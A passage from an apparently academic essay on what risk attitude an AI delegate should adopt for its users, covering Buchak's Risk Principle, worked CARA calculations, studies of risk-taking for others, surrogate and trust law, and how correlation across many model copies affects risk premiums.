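Clatterbuck and colleagues turn these views into two models of what an AI delegate is for. A *proxy agent* represents its user and should copy her risk attitude as closely as it can. This model fits the view that people value their risk attitudes for their own sake. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means of getting good results, and its developers fix or tightly limit its risk attitude. This fits the view that risk attitudes are only strategies.

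The proxy model is most convincing when other people will treat the delegate's acts as the user's own. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in a user's name misrepresents her if it is much bolder or more timid than she is. She may also refuse, with some justification, to take responsibility for what it did.

Retirement plans are a good example of the tool model. The investor doesn't pick each share, but chooses from a short menu that experts have prepared. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from the broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014:

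| Portfolio | Share in stocks | What $10,000 became | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

An investor can understand this table without knowing what a utility function is. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly offer a menu of AI travel assistants and publish how many flights each one's users missed and how long they waited in airports. A proxy that adapts to one person has no comparable track record.

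The Schwab menu also excludes the extremes of an all-stock or all-bond portfolio. AI developers must likewise decide whether to accommodate reckless users. An AI investment assistant that copied a sufficiently risk-seeking client would spend all his savings on lottery tickets. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers might have paternalistic reasons not to offer such an assistant, though they acknowledge that paternalism is controversial. They list several compromises between full deference and full control. One is deference with guardrails, where the delegate copies its user's risk attitude unless it is unreasonable. Another is a default that the user can adjust only within limits.

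Protecting third parties is a much less controversial reason to limit a delegate's risk attitude. People differ in how cautiously they drive, and a self-driving car could reasonably reflect some of that variation, but it shouldn't drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit because its passenger would. A passenger's risk aversion can also endanger others. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is extremely risk-averse about being late, so her car speeds to get the best chance of arriving on time. The car endangers other people even though it has copied her attitude accurately. Limits on the car's risk attitude wouldn't prevent this if they applied only to the passenger's own goals, so the designer also has to make the car count the harm to others.

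Many delegates acting at once can affect people who don't use them at all. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to traffic in Chicago, which sometimes moves at 20 miles per hour over the limit, so that cautious drivers must speed to keep up. If large numbers of risk-seeking AI agents entered a market, people who wanted to take part might similarly have to accept more risk than they liked. (Thoma has a separate argument that designers who settle many choices at once may have reason to use a different attitude from the individual user's.)

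Deference is even harder when the delegate serves several people. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, imagines two people who each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both have the risk weighting r(p) = p², so each values the flip at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 and would rather keep the 5. A delegate that defers to them must refuse the flip, even though it is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11. Mogensen concludes that respect for people's risk attitudes fits moral theories that require us to justify our acts to each person, and fits badly with theories on which only the goodness of the outcome matters. An assistant that manages a family's money would face this conflict in a mild form whenever a plan was good for the family as a whole but risky for each member.

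Some developers' standards apply whoever the user is. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks all current models to be "broadly safe", meaning that they should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current phase of development. This limits what a model may do for a risk-tolerant user, but it is not a risk attitude in the sense used here. An instruction to accept a worse expected outcome in return for less variance would be one, because it would tell the model how much to give up for safety even when human oversight was not at stake.

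### When the principal's attitude is unknown

A delegate can only defer to a risk attitude it knows, and a new assistant knows very little about its user. For this situation, Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes the *Risk Principle*, which says to use a person's own risk attitude if you know it and otherwise to choose as if she had the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable.

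Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks many people would reasonably choose heat for themselves, but that you should give your acquaintance ice unless you know he would take the risk. She contrasts this with buying him an ice cream when you don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla. You may pick either flavor, and if you learn that most people prefer chocolate, that is reason enough to buy it. But most people's willingness to risk the heat doesn't justify applying it to him if a sizeable minority would refuse.

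In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) speculates that a person could reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. At that ratio, a 50% chance of a better outcome gets a weight of only one sixth, so in the restaurant example a 50% chance of the dinner worth 100 would be worth about 17. An assistant that followed the Risk Principle for a new user would therefore prefer a certain dinner worth 20, which is very cautious for a dinner reservation.

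The principle has larger consequences when nobody can ask the people affected. Buchak considers a climate policy that leaves future people with a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and a 95% chance of 500. A stricter policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but leaves them with 0 otherwise. The first policy has the better average, −25 against −100. But with r(p) = p^2.5, which is close to her limit, the first policy is worth about −764 and the stricter one about −248. Since we don't know future people's risk attitudes, Buchak says we must choose for them as if they preferred the stricter policy.

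Buchak defends the principle by arguing that nobody could reasonably complain that such a choice was too risky. Somebody could still complain that it was too safe. She answers this objection with the example of a carpool driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back of her car don't work. The driver would need her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but she wouldn't need it to repair the belts first and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to leave on time without working belts.

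This judgement about seat belts is persuasive, but what it shows about risk attitudes is less clear. A risk-neutral driver might well repair the belts too, because a crash without a seat belt can kill and a late arrival is usually a nuisance. The judgement may also depend on a rule against exposing others to physical danger without their consent. Neither consideration would give an assistant a reason to be cautious with a restaurant booking.

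Clatterbuck and colleagues develop the objection about lost gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than his client makes her less likely to lose her savings, but also less likely to get the high returns she was willing to take risks for. Money she never earns is worth as much to her as money she loses. They argue that treating the loss as much more serious than the missed gain is already strongly risk-averse. If so, a developer who follows the Risk Principle is applying his own risk attitude when he chooses which attitude to use.

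In the 2017 paper, Buchak tries to explain the asymmetry by arguing that whoever ends up worse off under the delegate's choice is owed a stronger justification. If you treat a man's spasm with ice and he is left in moderate pain, you can tell him that heat might have caused him intense pain, but if you use heat and it leaves him in intense pain, it sounds irresponsible to say that it might have cured him. Many people will share that reaction, but it is close to the intuition that needed explaining. In 2019 she wrote that she did not know why the asymmetry exists, only that it seems to match our considered practices. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) connected taking risks for another person with distributing benefits and burdens across people. On that approach, a delegate might give extra weight to a person's worst possible future for the same reason that a government might give extra weight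 to its worst-off citizens. But the approach then needs a further reason why a known risk attitude should override this concern, as Thoma notes of an earlier version of the idea.

In some cases, caution seems the wrong default. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for another person even when it is worse on average, particularly when all the options are bad. Suppose someone will fall short of a minimally decent life unless a gamble succeeds. If the delegate chose the safe option, she could reasonably object that it had given her no chance of reaching that level.

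### What a wrong guess costs

The dispute is partly about whether it is worse for a delegate to be more cautious than its principal or bolder. If the principal has constant absolute risk aversion, one can calculate how much each mistake harms the principal.

Suppose she can buy any number of units, x, of a risky investment. Each unit earns μ more on average than leaving the money in a safe account, and the returns are normally distributed. All the units rise and fall together, so x units have a variance of x²σ². By the certainty-equivalent formula, the investment is worth this much to her:

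c(x) = μx − (α/2)σ²x²

This is largest when x = μ/(ασ²), where it equals μ²/(2ασ²). A delegate that thinks her coefficient is k times its true value will buy 1/k times the best amount. Putting that amount into the formula gives her a share of 2/k − 1/k² of the best attainable gain. The share she loses is therefore

1 − 2/k + 1/k² = (1 − 1/k)²

If the delegate doubles her coefficient, she loses 25% of the gain. If it halves the coefficient, she loses all of it. Suppose each unit earns $4 on average with a standard deviation of $20, and her α is 0.001 per dollar:

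| Coefficient the delegate uses | Units it buys | Average gain | Her risk premium | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (double) | 5 | $20 | $5 | $15 |
| 0.001 (correct) | 10 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| 0.0005 (half) | 20 | $80 | $80 | $0 |
| 0.00033 (a third) | 30 | $120 | $180 | −$60 |

Even the most timid delegate can cost her at most the $20 she could have gained, because the worst it can do is buy nothing, while a bold delegate can cost her any amount. This seems to support Buchak without assuming that losses matter more than missed gains.

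But the asymmetry comes from measuring the mistake as a multiple of the coefficient. The loss is symmetric when the mistake is measured in units bought, since buying 15 units instead of 10 leaves her with $15, as buying 5 does. Halving the coefficient is worse than doubling it because halving adds ten units and doubling removes only five. So the argument for caution is good if a delegate is as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but not if it is as likely to buy five units too many as five too few.

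Too much caution can even be worse than too little when the delegate can't choose the size of the risk. Suppose it must accept or reject a whole project with a standard deviation of $20, and the principal's α is 0.01, so her risk premium is $2. A delegate that doubles α requires the project to earn at least $4 more on average than the safe option. It might reject one that earns $3.90 more, which would have been worth $1.90 to her. A delegate that halves α requires only $1 more. It might accept a project that earns $1.10 more, which costs her 90 cents. In such choices, doubling α can cost her up to $2 and halving it only up to $1.

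Both calculations support the same default for a delegate that doesn't know the coefficient. Suppose that half of all users have an α of 0.0005 and half an α of 0.002, and that the delegate must buy the same number of units of the first investment for each of them. The average value to them is μx minus half of the *average* coefficient times σ²x², so the delegate does best by acting on the average coefficient, 0.00125. The same rule is best for accepting or rejecting whole projects. It buys 8 units, which are worth $16 to the users on average:

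| Default coefficient | Units it buys | Average worth to the users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (the bolder users') | 20 | −$20 |
| 0.001 (twice the bolder users', half the cautious users') | 10 | $15 |
| 0.00125 (the average) | 8 | $16 |
| 0.002 (the cautious users') | 5 | $13.75 |

Adopting the bolder users' attitude is by far the worst policy. Adopting the most cautious users' attitude, as the Risk Principle recommends, is much better, but it still gives up $2.25 per user compared with using the average coefficient. This calculation counts a dollar of benefit equally for every user, which Buchak need not accept. She wants a choice that no individual could reasonably reject as too risky, and a cautious user who got 8 units could still object that they would have bought only 5.

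If the delegate knew each user's coefficient, it would buy 20 units for the bolder users and 5 for the cautious ones, and the investment would be worth $25 per user on average, $9 more than with the best default. An assistant that can ask its user a short question before committing her money will usually gain more by asking than by choosing a good default.

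## How do people take risks for others, and what does the law expect of them?

Buchak defends caution on other people's behalf partly by saying that it matches our considered practices. Psychologists and economists have compared the risks people take for themselves with the risks they take for someone else, and have found almost no difference on average.

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants that compared the risks people take for others with those they take for themselves. The average difference was 0.009 standard deviations, well below the 0.2 conventionally considered small. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.11, with positive numbers meaning more risk for the other person.

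Two other meta-analyses also found small average differences. Pavel Atanasov's, which covers 18 studies and 4,784 people, found that choices for others were more cautious by 0.15, according to Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) found an average of 0.10. But it also found gaps of 0.66 to 0.78 in the opposite direction in studies that used high-stakes hypothetical scenarios, according to Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025).

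An average near zero can hide large gaps that cancel out. Batteux and colleagues found some when they split their results by the kind of choice:

| Kind of choice | Number of results | Average gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 9 | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.82 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.27 | −0.43 to −0.11 |
| Financial, all | 54 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Financial, gains only | 24 | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.33 |
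| Financial, losses only | 12 | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |
| Financial, gains with a possible loss | 18 | −0.02 | −0.20 to 0.16 |

In medical choices, such as those about treatments and vaccines, people are more cautious for others than for themselves. In interpersonal choices, such as whether to ask someone out, people take chances for a friend that they would avoid themselves. Batteux and colleagues suggest that people do what others would approve of, and that we may value caution in medicine and some daring in relationships. The interpersonal gap is the largest in the table, but every study behind it used or adapted the scenarios from a single earlier paper.

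In the financial studies, the results depend on whether people are choosing between gains or between losses. Most people are risk-averse over gains, but many would rather flip a coin to lose either $100 or nothing than lose $50 for certain. Both tendencies seem to weaken when the money belongs to someone else.

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers, *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, found this pattern with choices that affected real recipients. Risk-averse participants took more risk for strangers than for themselves, and risk-seeking participants took less. The pattern didn't appear when participants chose for friends. It should have if the pattern were only a statistical artefact, caused by people who give extreme answers on one test tending to give milder ones on the next.

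People may take more risk for others because a stranger's loss frightens them less than their own. *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) found that people made the same choices for themselves and others when nobody could lose money, but took more risk for others when losses were possible. Other results conflict with this explanation. Atanasov found that people were more cautious for others, but only where losses were possible. *Self-other differences in decision making under risk* (2018) found that people were more cautious for others when choosing between gains, but not when both options were risky. It suggests that choosers feel responsible for the result, and they may feel this most when they have turned down a sure gain.

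Most of these studies used students and other laypeople, but Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian professionals and found no consistent difference between choices for oneself and choices for a client or colleague. Most participants faced a scenario from their own work, such as financial advisers choosing a pension investment or hospital managers deciding how to handle layoffs. The individual experiments could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 0.25 to 0.4, so a small difference may exist. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants had nothing to lose by getting them wrong.

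The financial studies used real stakes, but the stakes were small. All but one of those in the 2019 meta-analysis used two- or three-digit sums, and participants usually received less than ten dollars or pounds. This makes the studies weak evidence about how people would invest someone else's life savings.

### Blame and cost

People seem to become more cautious for others when they expect to answer for the result. Batteux and colleagues had too few studies of this to pool, but they describe several. In one investment task, people took more risk with others' money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when the experimenters held them accountable. In another, where recipients got feedback on the chooser's decisions, people took less risk for others. One study found that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear the legal consequences.

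If doctors are cautious partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, that part of their caution is a poor model for an AI delegate. If a designer copied it, patients would give up good treatments to guard against a lawsuit that nobody can bring against the AI itself.

The cost of helping also affects the results. In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) asked 267 Americans to value a stranger's payoffs in terms of their own money. Suppose a participant would be equally happy with a sure $9 or an even chance of $18.50. The experimenters multiplied both amounts by 1.5, giving a sure $13.50 or an even chance of $27.75, and asked how much of her own money she valued as much as the stranger getting each one. If she put a higher value on the sure sum, she was more risk-averse for the stranger than for herself.

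About a fifth of participants cared almost only about their own payoff. When the chance of winning was even, 45% of the rest were more cautious for the stranger than for themselves, and 24% were less cautious. But when the same people chose between two payoffs for the stranger, at no cost to themselves, 25% were more cautious and 63% were less cautious.

Agranov and colleagues trust the costly version more, because its results were more consistent and better predicted answers to a further question. They estimate from it that participants treat an even chance of $100 as worth about $33 when it is their own and about $28 when it is the stranger's. However, they also describe an experiment by Christine Exley in which people used risk as an excuse for selfishness, becoming less willing to give to a charity when the donation might come to nothing. The costly version gives participants the same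 excuse, so the free version seems the closer comparison for an unpaid AI delegate. Neither version tests the effect of a bonus, because the chooser never profits when the stranger's gamble succeeds.

### How well do people know each other's wishes?

Most of these experiments can't show whether people would defer to a recipient's known risk attitude, because they don't reveal it. Agranov and colleagues describe one in which people chose no differently for a group than for themselves until they learned how risk-averse the other members were, and then they chose more cautiously. (Language models vary too: Mikaelson and colleagues found that several new ones ignore who will benefit, while others are more cautious for a human.)

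In *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023), investors' own risk preferences did not predict the risk tolerance of the experts they chose. The investors generally preferred experts with at least medium risk tolerance, partly because the more risk-tolerant experts showed higher past earnings.

Medicine has better evidence about matching, because doctors ask relatives to predict what a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs, each made up of a patient and the surrogate who would decide for them. Patients said which treatments they would want in situations such as a coma, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin.

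Even 68% may overstate surrogates' skill at predicting patients' choices, since many patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 195 of 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug, and surrogates predicted their patients' answers correctly 96% of the time. Always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. In another scenario, 43 patients would have joined a clinical trial, but their surrogates predicted this for only nine.

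Shalowitz and colleagues (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a simple rule that assumes patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. On a set of easier scenarios, the rule correctly predicted what patients wanted 78.5% of the time, and surrogates did so 78.4% of the time. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates. The rule is always wrong about the minority who want something unusual, but a more detailed one could use a patient's age, religion and other characteristics.

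Later work has not found much improvement. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, report a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 older Swiss adults about their partners' end-of-life wishes. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well. On average, respondents matched their partner's exact answer on only about 5 of 11 questions, although they could usually tell whether something was important to their partner.

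It is unclear how much prior discussion improves surrogates' predictions. The 2006 review found that it did not make them more accurate. But in one study of 300 pairs that Clayton and colleagues include, the odds of a correct prediction were almost twice as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care with the surrogate in detail. In another, surrogates who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia all predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. That study had 14 pairs, but it suggests that some surrogates know the patient well enough to predict correctly, and predict wrongly because they picture the illness differently from the patient.

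These studies test how well relatives predict a patient's choices, not how well they know his attitude to risk. His choices also depend on how he values life in a coma. Still, the studies suggest that a delegate could know its principal well, and be confident of what she wants, yet choose differently than she would.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

When a patient can't make a decision and hasn't named a surrogate, most US states direct doctors to one. The law usually requires the surrogate to use *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision the patient would have made if able. When nobody knows what the patient would have wanted, the surrogate typically applies the other main standard, *best interests*, and chooses whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

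The two standards can require different treatments for Thoma's cautious patient. Substituted judgment requires the treatment that is certain to shorten her life by two years, while a surrogate who measured her interests by expected years of life would choose the riskier one. In practice the difference is often smaller, because a patient's values help determine what is good for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the patient's preferences as central to both standards.

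Surrogates don't always follow the official order, which puts the patient's wishes before the patient's best interests. For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates about software that would predict a patient's wishes. Twenty-one supported the idea. The other five said they would not use it because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

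### Managing other people's money

A trustee manages money for beneficiaries. The *prudent investor rule*, which most US states have adopted in some form, requires her to invest as a prudent investor would, with reasonable care, skill and caution. How much risk is appropriate depends on the trust. Utah Code's *Standard of care* (2025), one version of the rule, requires an overall strategy with risk and return objectives "reasonably suited to the trust". A fund that must pay a widow's rent next year calls for safer investments than one that will pay for a baby's education. Whoever sets up the trust can also set how much risk to take in its terms. Under the Texas Code (2009), a trustee who reasonably relies on those terms is not liable to a beneficiary for doing so.

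Older common-law rules were more restrictive. According to the law firm Stimmel Law, heavy losses in the 1970s helped discredit them, and the Uniform Prudent Investor Act followed in 1994. Trustees now judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio, so a risky share can be prudent if the other holdings balance it. The Alaska Legislature's *Sponsor Statement for House Bill 321* argued that the new rules would probably earn beneficiaries more and protect their capital better through diversification. If that is right, the old rules' caution cost beneficiaries money without making their capital safer.

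The US *suitability* rule requires a broker to have good reason to believe that a recommendation suits the particular customer, given her finances, time horizon, need for cash and risk tolerance. Since 2020, a stricter federal rule, Regulation Best Interest, has covered recommendations to ordinary investors. It requires the broker to act in the customer's best interest and not put his own interest first, but he must still consider her risk tolerance. Because he must also consider her finances, a high tolerance for risk doesn't by itself make a speculative investment suitable.

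Many employees never say how they want their retirement savings invested. A 2007 rule from the US Department of Labor protects employers from liability for losses on these savings if they use an approved type of default investment and meet other conditions. One approved type is the target-date fund, which moves from shares towards bonds as the saver approaches retirement. The rule explicitly does not require such a fund to consider an individual's risk tolerance. Another approved type is a balanced fund with a level of risk that suits the plan's members as a whole.

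These rules leave different things to the individual case:

| Rule | What the delegate must match | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted judgment | The patient's likely choice | No set level of caution |
| Best interests | The patient's needs and known values | The aim of promoting well-being |
| Prudent investor rule | The trust's purposes and circumstances | Care, skill and caution |
| Suitability and Regulation Best Interest | The customer's finances, plans and risk tolerance | The broker's duty of care |
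| Default retirement investments | The saver's age, or the plan's membership | The approved types of fund |

The default rule is the closest to an AI assistant's position with a new user, and it conflicts with Buchak's Risk Principle. Under that principle, a delegate should assume that a saver who hasn't stated a preference has the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, so the obvious default is a fund that preserves her capital. But the Department of Labor generally allowed such funds as new defaults for only the first 120 days, because it thought they were unlikely to earn enough for retirement. Buchak could reply that a saver who ends up poor is badly off however she got there, so even a very cautious person should want some shares. That seems right, but then a delegate can't identify the cautious option without knowing what the money is for.

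### What a human adviser has to lose

The law can give human delegates considerable discretion partly because they have something to lose. A trustee who breaches her duty may have to repay the trust personally, and a dishonest broker can lose his career. An AI system has no savings or career, so any legal penalty falls on its developer or on the business that uses it. If users can sue a developer for losses but not for missed gains, the developer has a reason to train its models to act defensively, as doctors do when they fear lawsuits.

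Trust law reduces this problem by judging a trustee on the facts she had when she decided, rather than on how the investment turned out. A developer could grade a model's choices the same way. If the developer penalised every failed gamble without giving equal credit for successful ones, the model would learn to avoid risks that its users would want it to take.

A human adviser also serves relatively few clients. She can meet them, ask what they are saving for and notice when a client who called himself adventurous panics at his first loss. If she misjudges how much risk to take, she mostly harms her own clients, and advisers at other firms may well have judged differently. When one AI model advises millions of people, the same misjudgement can affect all of them at once.

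## Does acting in many copies call for more risk aversion or less?

When copies of a model make the same kind of choice a million times, their good and bad luck should even out, which seems a reason for less risk aversion in each choice. But the copies also share the model's flaws, so their mistakes may happen together instead of evening out, which seems a reason for more. Which argument applies depends mostly on who bears the combined result.

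### For whom does each copy choose?

Thoma describes decision-making machines as *moral proxies* for the people they act for, and argues that it is often unclear who those people are. She calls this the *moral proxy problem*. A self-driving car might act for its passenger, who would otherwise have been driving, or for its designer or a regulator, who can decide how thousands of cars will behave. She thinks the problem matters especially under risk, because a cautious choice that looks reasonable when made once can look unreasonable to someone who has to make it many times.

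Thoma's main example is an automated rescue centre that can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people or nobody. Going to the second saves 1.5 lives on average, so a risk-neutral centre that values all lives equally sends the team there. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first accident, even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

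Now suppose a designer must set a single policy for 100 such choices with independent outcomes. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average. The second policy saves fewer people than the first only if the team succeeds 33 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%. Thoma concludes that a designer who still chose the safe policy would be unreasonably risk-averse.

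She makes the same argument about a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average, but Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying is only about one in 10,000.

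The smaller the risky option's average advantage, the more repetitions the argument needs. Thoma also considers a rescue with only a 34% chance of saving three people, which is barely better on average than saving one for certain. Over 100 such choices, the risky policy still has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. That chance falls below 1% only after roughly 27,000 choices. A widely used AI system could make that many choices of this kind, though no human coordinator does.

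Thoma gives reasons for taking either perspective. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and a designer can respect this by letting users set the system's risk attitude. If that is impossible and the designer doesn't know users' attitudes, Buchak's Risk Principle would be one way to choose for them. Users are also closer to the harm. A passenger decides to use a self-driving car and may die in a crash or have to live with the memory of one, so feeling responsible for a choice she would never have made is a burden.

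Designers, however, settle many choices at once. If they acted purely as each user's proxy, they would have to ignore extra deaths that they know are almost certain. Luck also partly determines whose car meets an emergency, which is a reason to hold the company responsible instead of the passenger. But adopting the designer's perspective gives companies and governments control over choices that people used to make for themselves. Users and designers also can't easily share the responsibility, since each could object to being blamed for a policy that made sense only from the other's position. In a shorter essay, Thoma adds that the right answer may depend on the context.

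The rescue case is unusually favourable to the designer's perspective, because the people in danger should want the risky policy too. Suppose there is one victim at the first accident and three at the second. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four has a 25% chance of rescue under the safe policy and a 37.5% chance under the risky one. Since she can only live or die, she should prefer the higher chance however risk-averse she is.

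An assistant that manages its users' money is in a different position. Suppose 100 users can each take a sure $100 or a 50% chance of $300. If they all gamble, their total will almost certainly be more than $10,000, but about half of them will get nothing. The high total doesn't help a cautious user who loses, unless the winners share with her. A predictable total is a good reason to take more risk only for someone who receives the total or a share of it.

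### Adding risks and sharing them

Even someone who receives the whole total may have no reason to become less risk-averse as the number of gambles grows. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson described offering his colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused a single toss but said he would accept a hundred. This is the rescue case with money, because he would be giving up $100 for an even chance of $300. A hundred tosses would win him $5,000 on average, and he would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, which again has a probability of about 0.04%.

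Samuelson called this reasoning a fallacy of large numbers. A hundred tosses are less likely to lose money than one, but the maximum loss rises from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson showed that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series should also refuse the series. After 99 tosses, the maximiser would refuse the last one, so he should treat the 99th as if it were the last and refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

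A CARA chooser meets this condition because her attitude to risk doesn't change with her wealth. When gambles are independent, the expected value of exp(−α × total) is the product of the separate expected values, so her certainty equivalents add up. If α is 0.005 per dollar, one of Samuelson's bets is worth −$1.65 to her and a hundred are worth −$165, so her risk premium per bet stays the same.

Hardly anyone would turn down an average gain of $5,000 to avoid a 0.04% chance of losing money, so this looks like another case where one α doesn't fit both small and large stakes. Samuelson's condition is also demanding, since the person must refuse the bet however rich the earlier tosses have made him. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

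Pure risk aversion gives a different result. Suppose the designer of the rescue centre values every life equally but weights probabilities by r(p) = p². He values a single attempt at the second accident at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, so he prefers to save one person for certain. But if he evaluates 100 independent attempts as a single gamble, they are worth about 141.5 lives, and his risk premium falls from 0.75 lives per attempt to less than 0.09. With this weighting, the total premium is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the total number of lives saved, which grows only with the square root of the number of attempts, whereas the CARA premium depends on the variance, which grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

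So Thoma's conclusion holds for a designer whose caution is of this second kind, but not for one with CARA preferences over the total. She is right, though, that Samuelson's charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to her two decision-makers, because the human coordinator never faces the hundred choices together and the designer never faces just one.

Samuelson also argued that, contrary to common belief, an insurance company increases its risk by insuring more ships, because each extra ship adds to the variance of its total losses. Dividing the risk among many owners does reduce it, because each owner then bears only a little of every ship's loss.

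Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind applied this to public investment in 1970. Suppose n people share a project with variance σ² equally. Each person's share has a variance of σ²/n², so each has a risk premium of (α/2)σ²/n². Adding up all n premiums gives

(α/2)σ²/n

which approaches zero as n grows. If the project has a standard deviation of $20 and everyone's α is 0.01, the premium is $2 for one person and 2 cents in total for a hundred. Arrow and Lind concluded that when the public bears the risk, a government should evaluate its investments by their expected value. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes their explanation that this works because the government spreads the risk among many people, and not because it pools many investments.

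Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, gave a shorter proof and criticised the theorem's applicability, including its unstated assumptions about the public sector. One important condition is that the project's returns are independent of people's other income. A project that fails mainly in recessions takes money from people when they can least afford it. Some harms also can't be divided among the people affected. If an AI system shuts down a city's water supply, every resident loses their whole supply.

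### When the outcomes are correlated

The figure of 0.04% depends on the rescues being independent. Suppose instead that every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total is then the sum of the n separate variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each outcome paired with each of the n − 1 others:

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The number of lives saved in one attempt at the second accident has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the total over 100 independent attempts has a standard deviation of 15. If ρ is 0.1, the term in brackets is 10.9 and the standard deviation of the total rises to about 49.5. The chance of saving fewer than 100 people is then about 16%, using a normal approximation. With perfect correlation, the policy saves either 300 people or nobody, so that chance is 50%.

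The average is 150 in every case, so correlation alone gives a risk-neutral designer no reason to change the policy. For a designer with the squared weighting, the risky policy is worth about 122 lives when ρ is 0.1, but only 75 when ρ is 1. He should go back to the safe policy once ρ exceeds about one third.

Even if the accidents are unrelated, their results can be correlated if the same model estimates the odds each time and its estimates are wrong. Suppose it puts the chance of success at 50%, when the true figure is equally likely to be 30% or 70% and is the same at every accident. The risky policy still saves 150 people on average, but the pairwise correlation is now 0.16 and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is about 39%. Thoma leaves this out of her calculation because she assumes that the machine has the correct odds.

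The variance formula also gives the risk premium. If one party with constant absolute risk aversion bears the whole total, its premium per choice is

(α/2)σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If n people share n risks equally, each person bears 1/n of the total, which divides the variance by n². The premium per person, which is also the premium per choice, is then

(α/2)σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

As n grows, this falls towards (α/2)σ²ρ and no further. Sharing removes the risk that is peculiar to each choice but leaves the risk they have in common. With 100 choices, a standard deviation of $20 each and an α of 0.01 for everyone, the premiums per choice are:

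| Correlation | Each user bears her own outcome | 100 users share all the outcomes | One person bears all the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | $0.02 | $2.00 |
| 0.1 | $2.00 | $0.22 | $21.80 |
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $1.01 | $101.00 |
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $200.00 |

A user who bears only her own outcome has a premium of $2 regardless of what happens to other users. Her assistant has no reason to become more cautious because other copies might fail on the same day, or bolder because good and bad luck will even out across them. Other copies' failures matter to her only if they affect her own outcome, as when thousands of assistants sell the same shares and her savings lose value. In that case her own possible outcomes are worse, and an assistant that evaluates them correctly needs no extra risk aversion.

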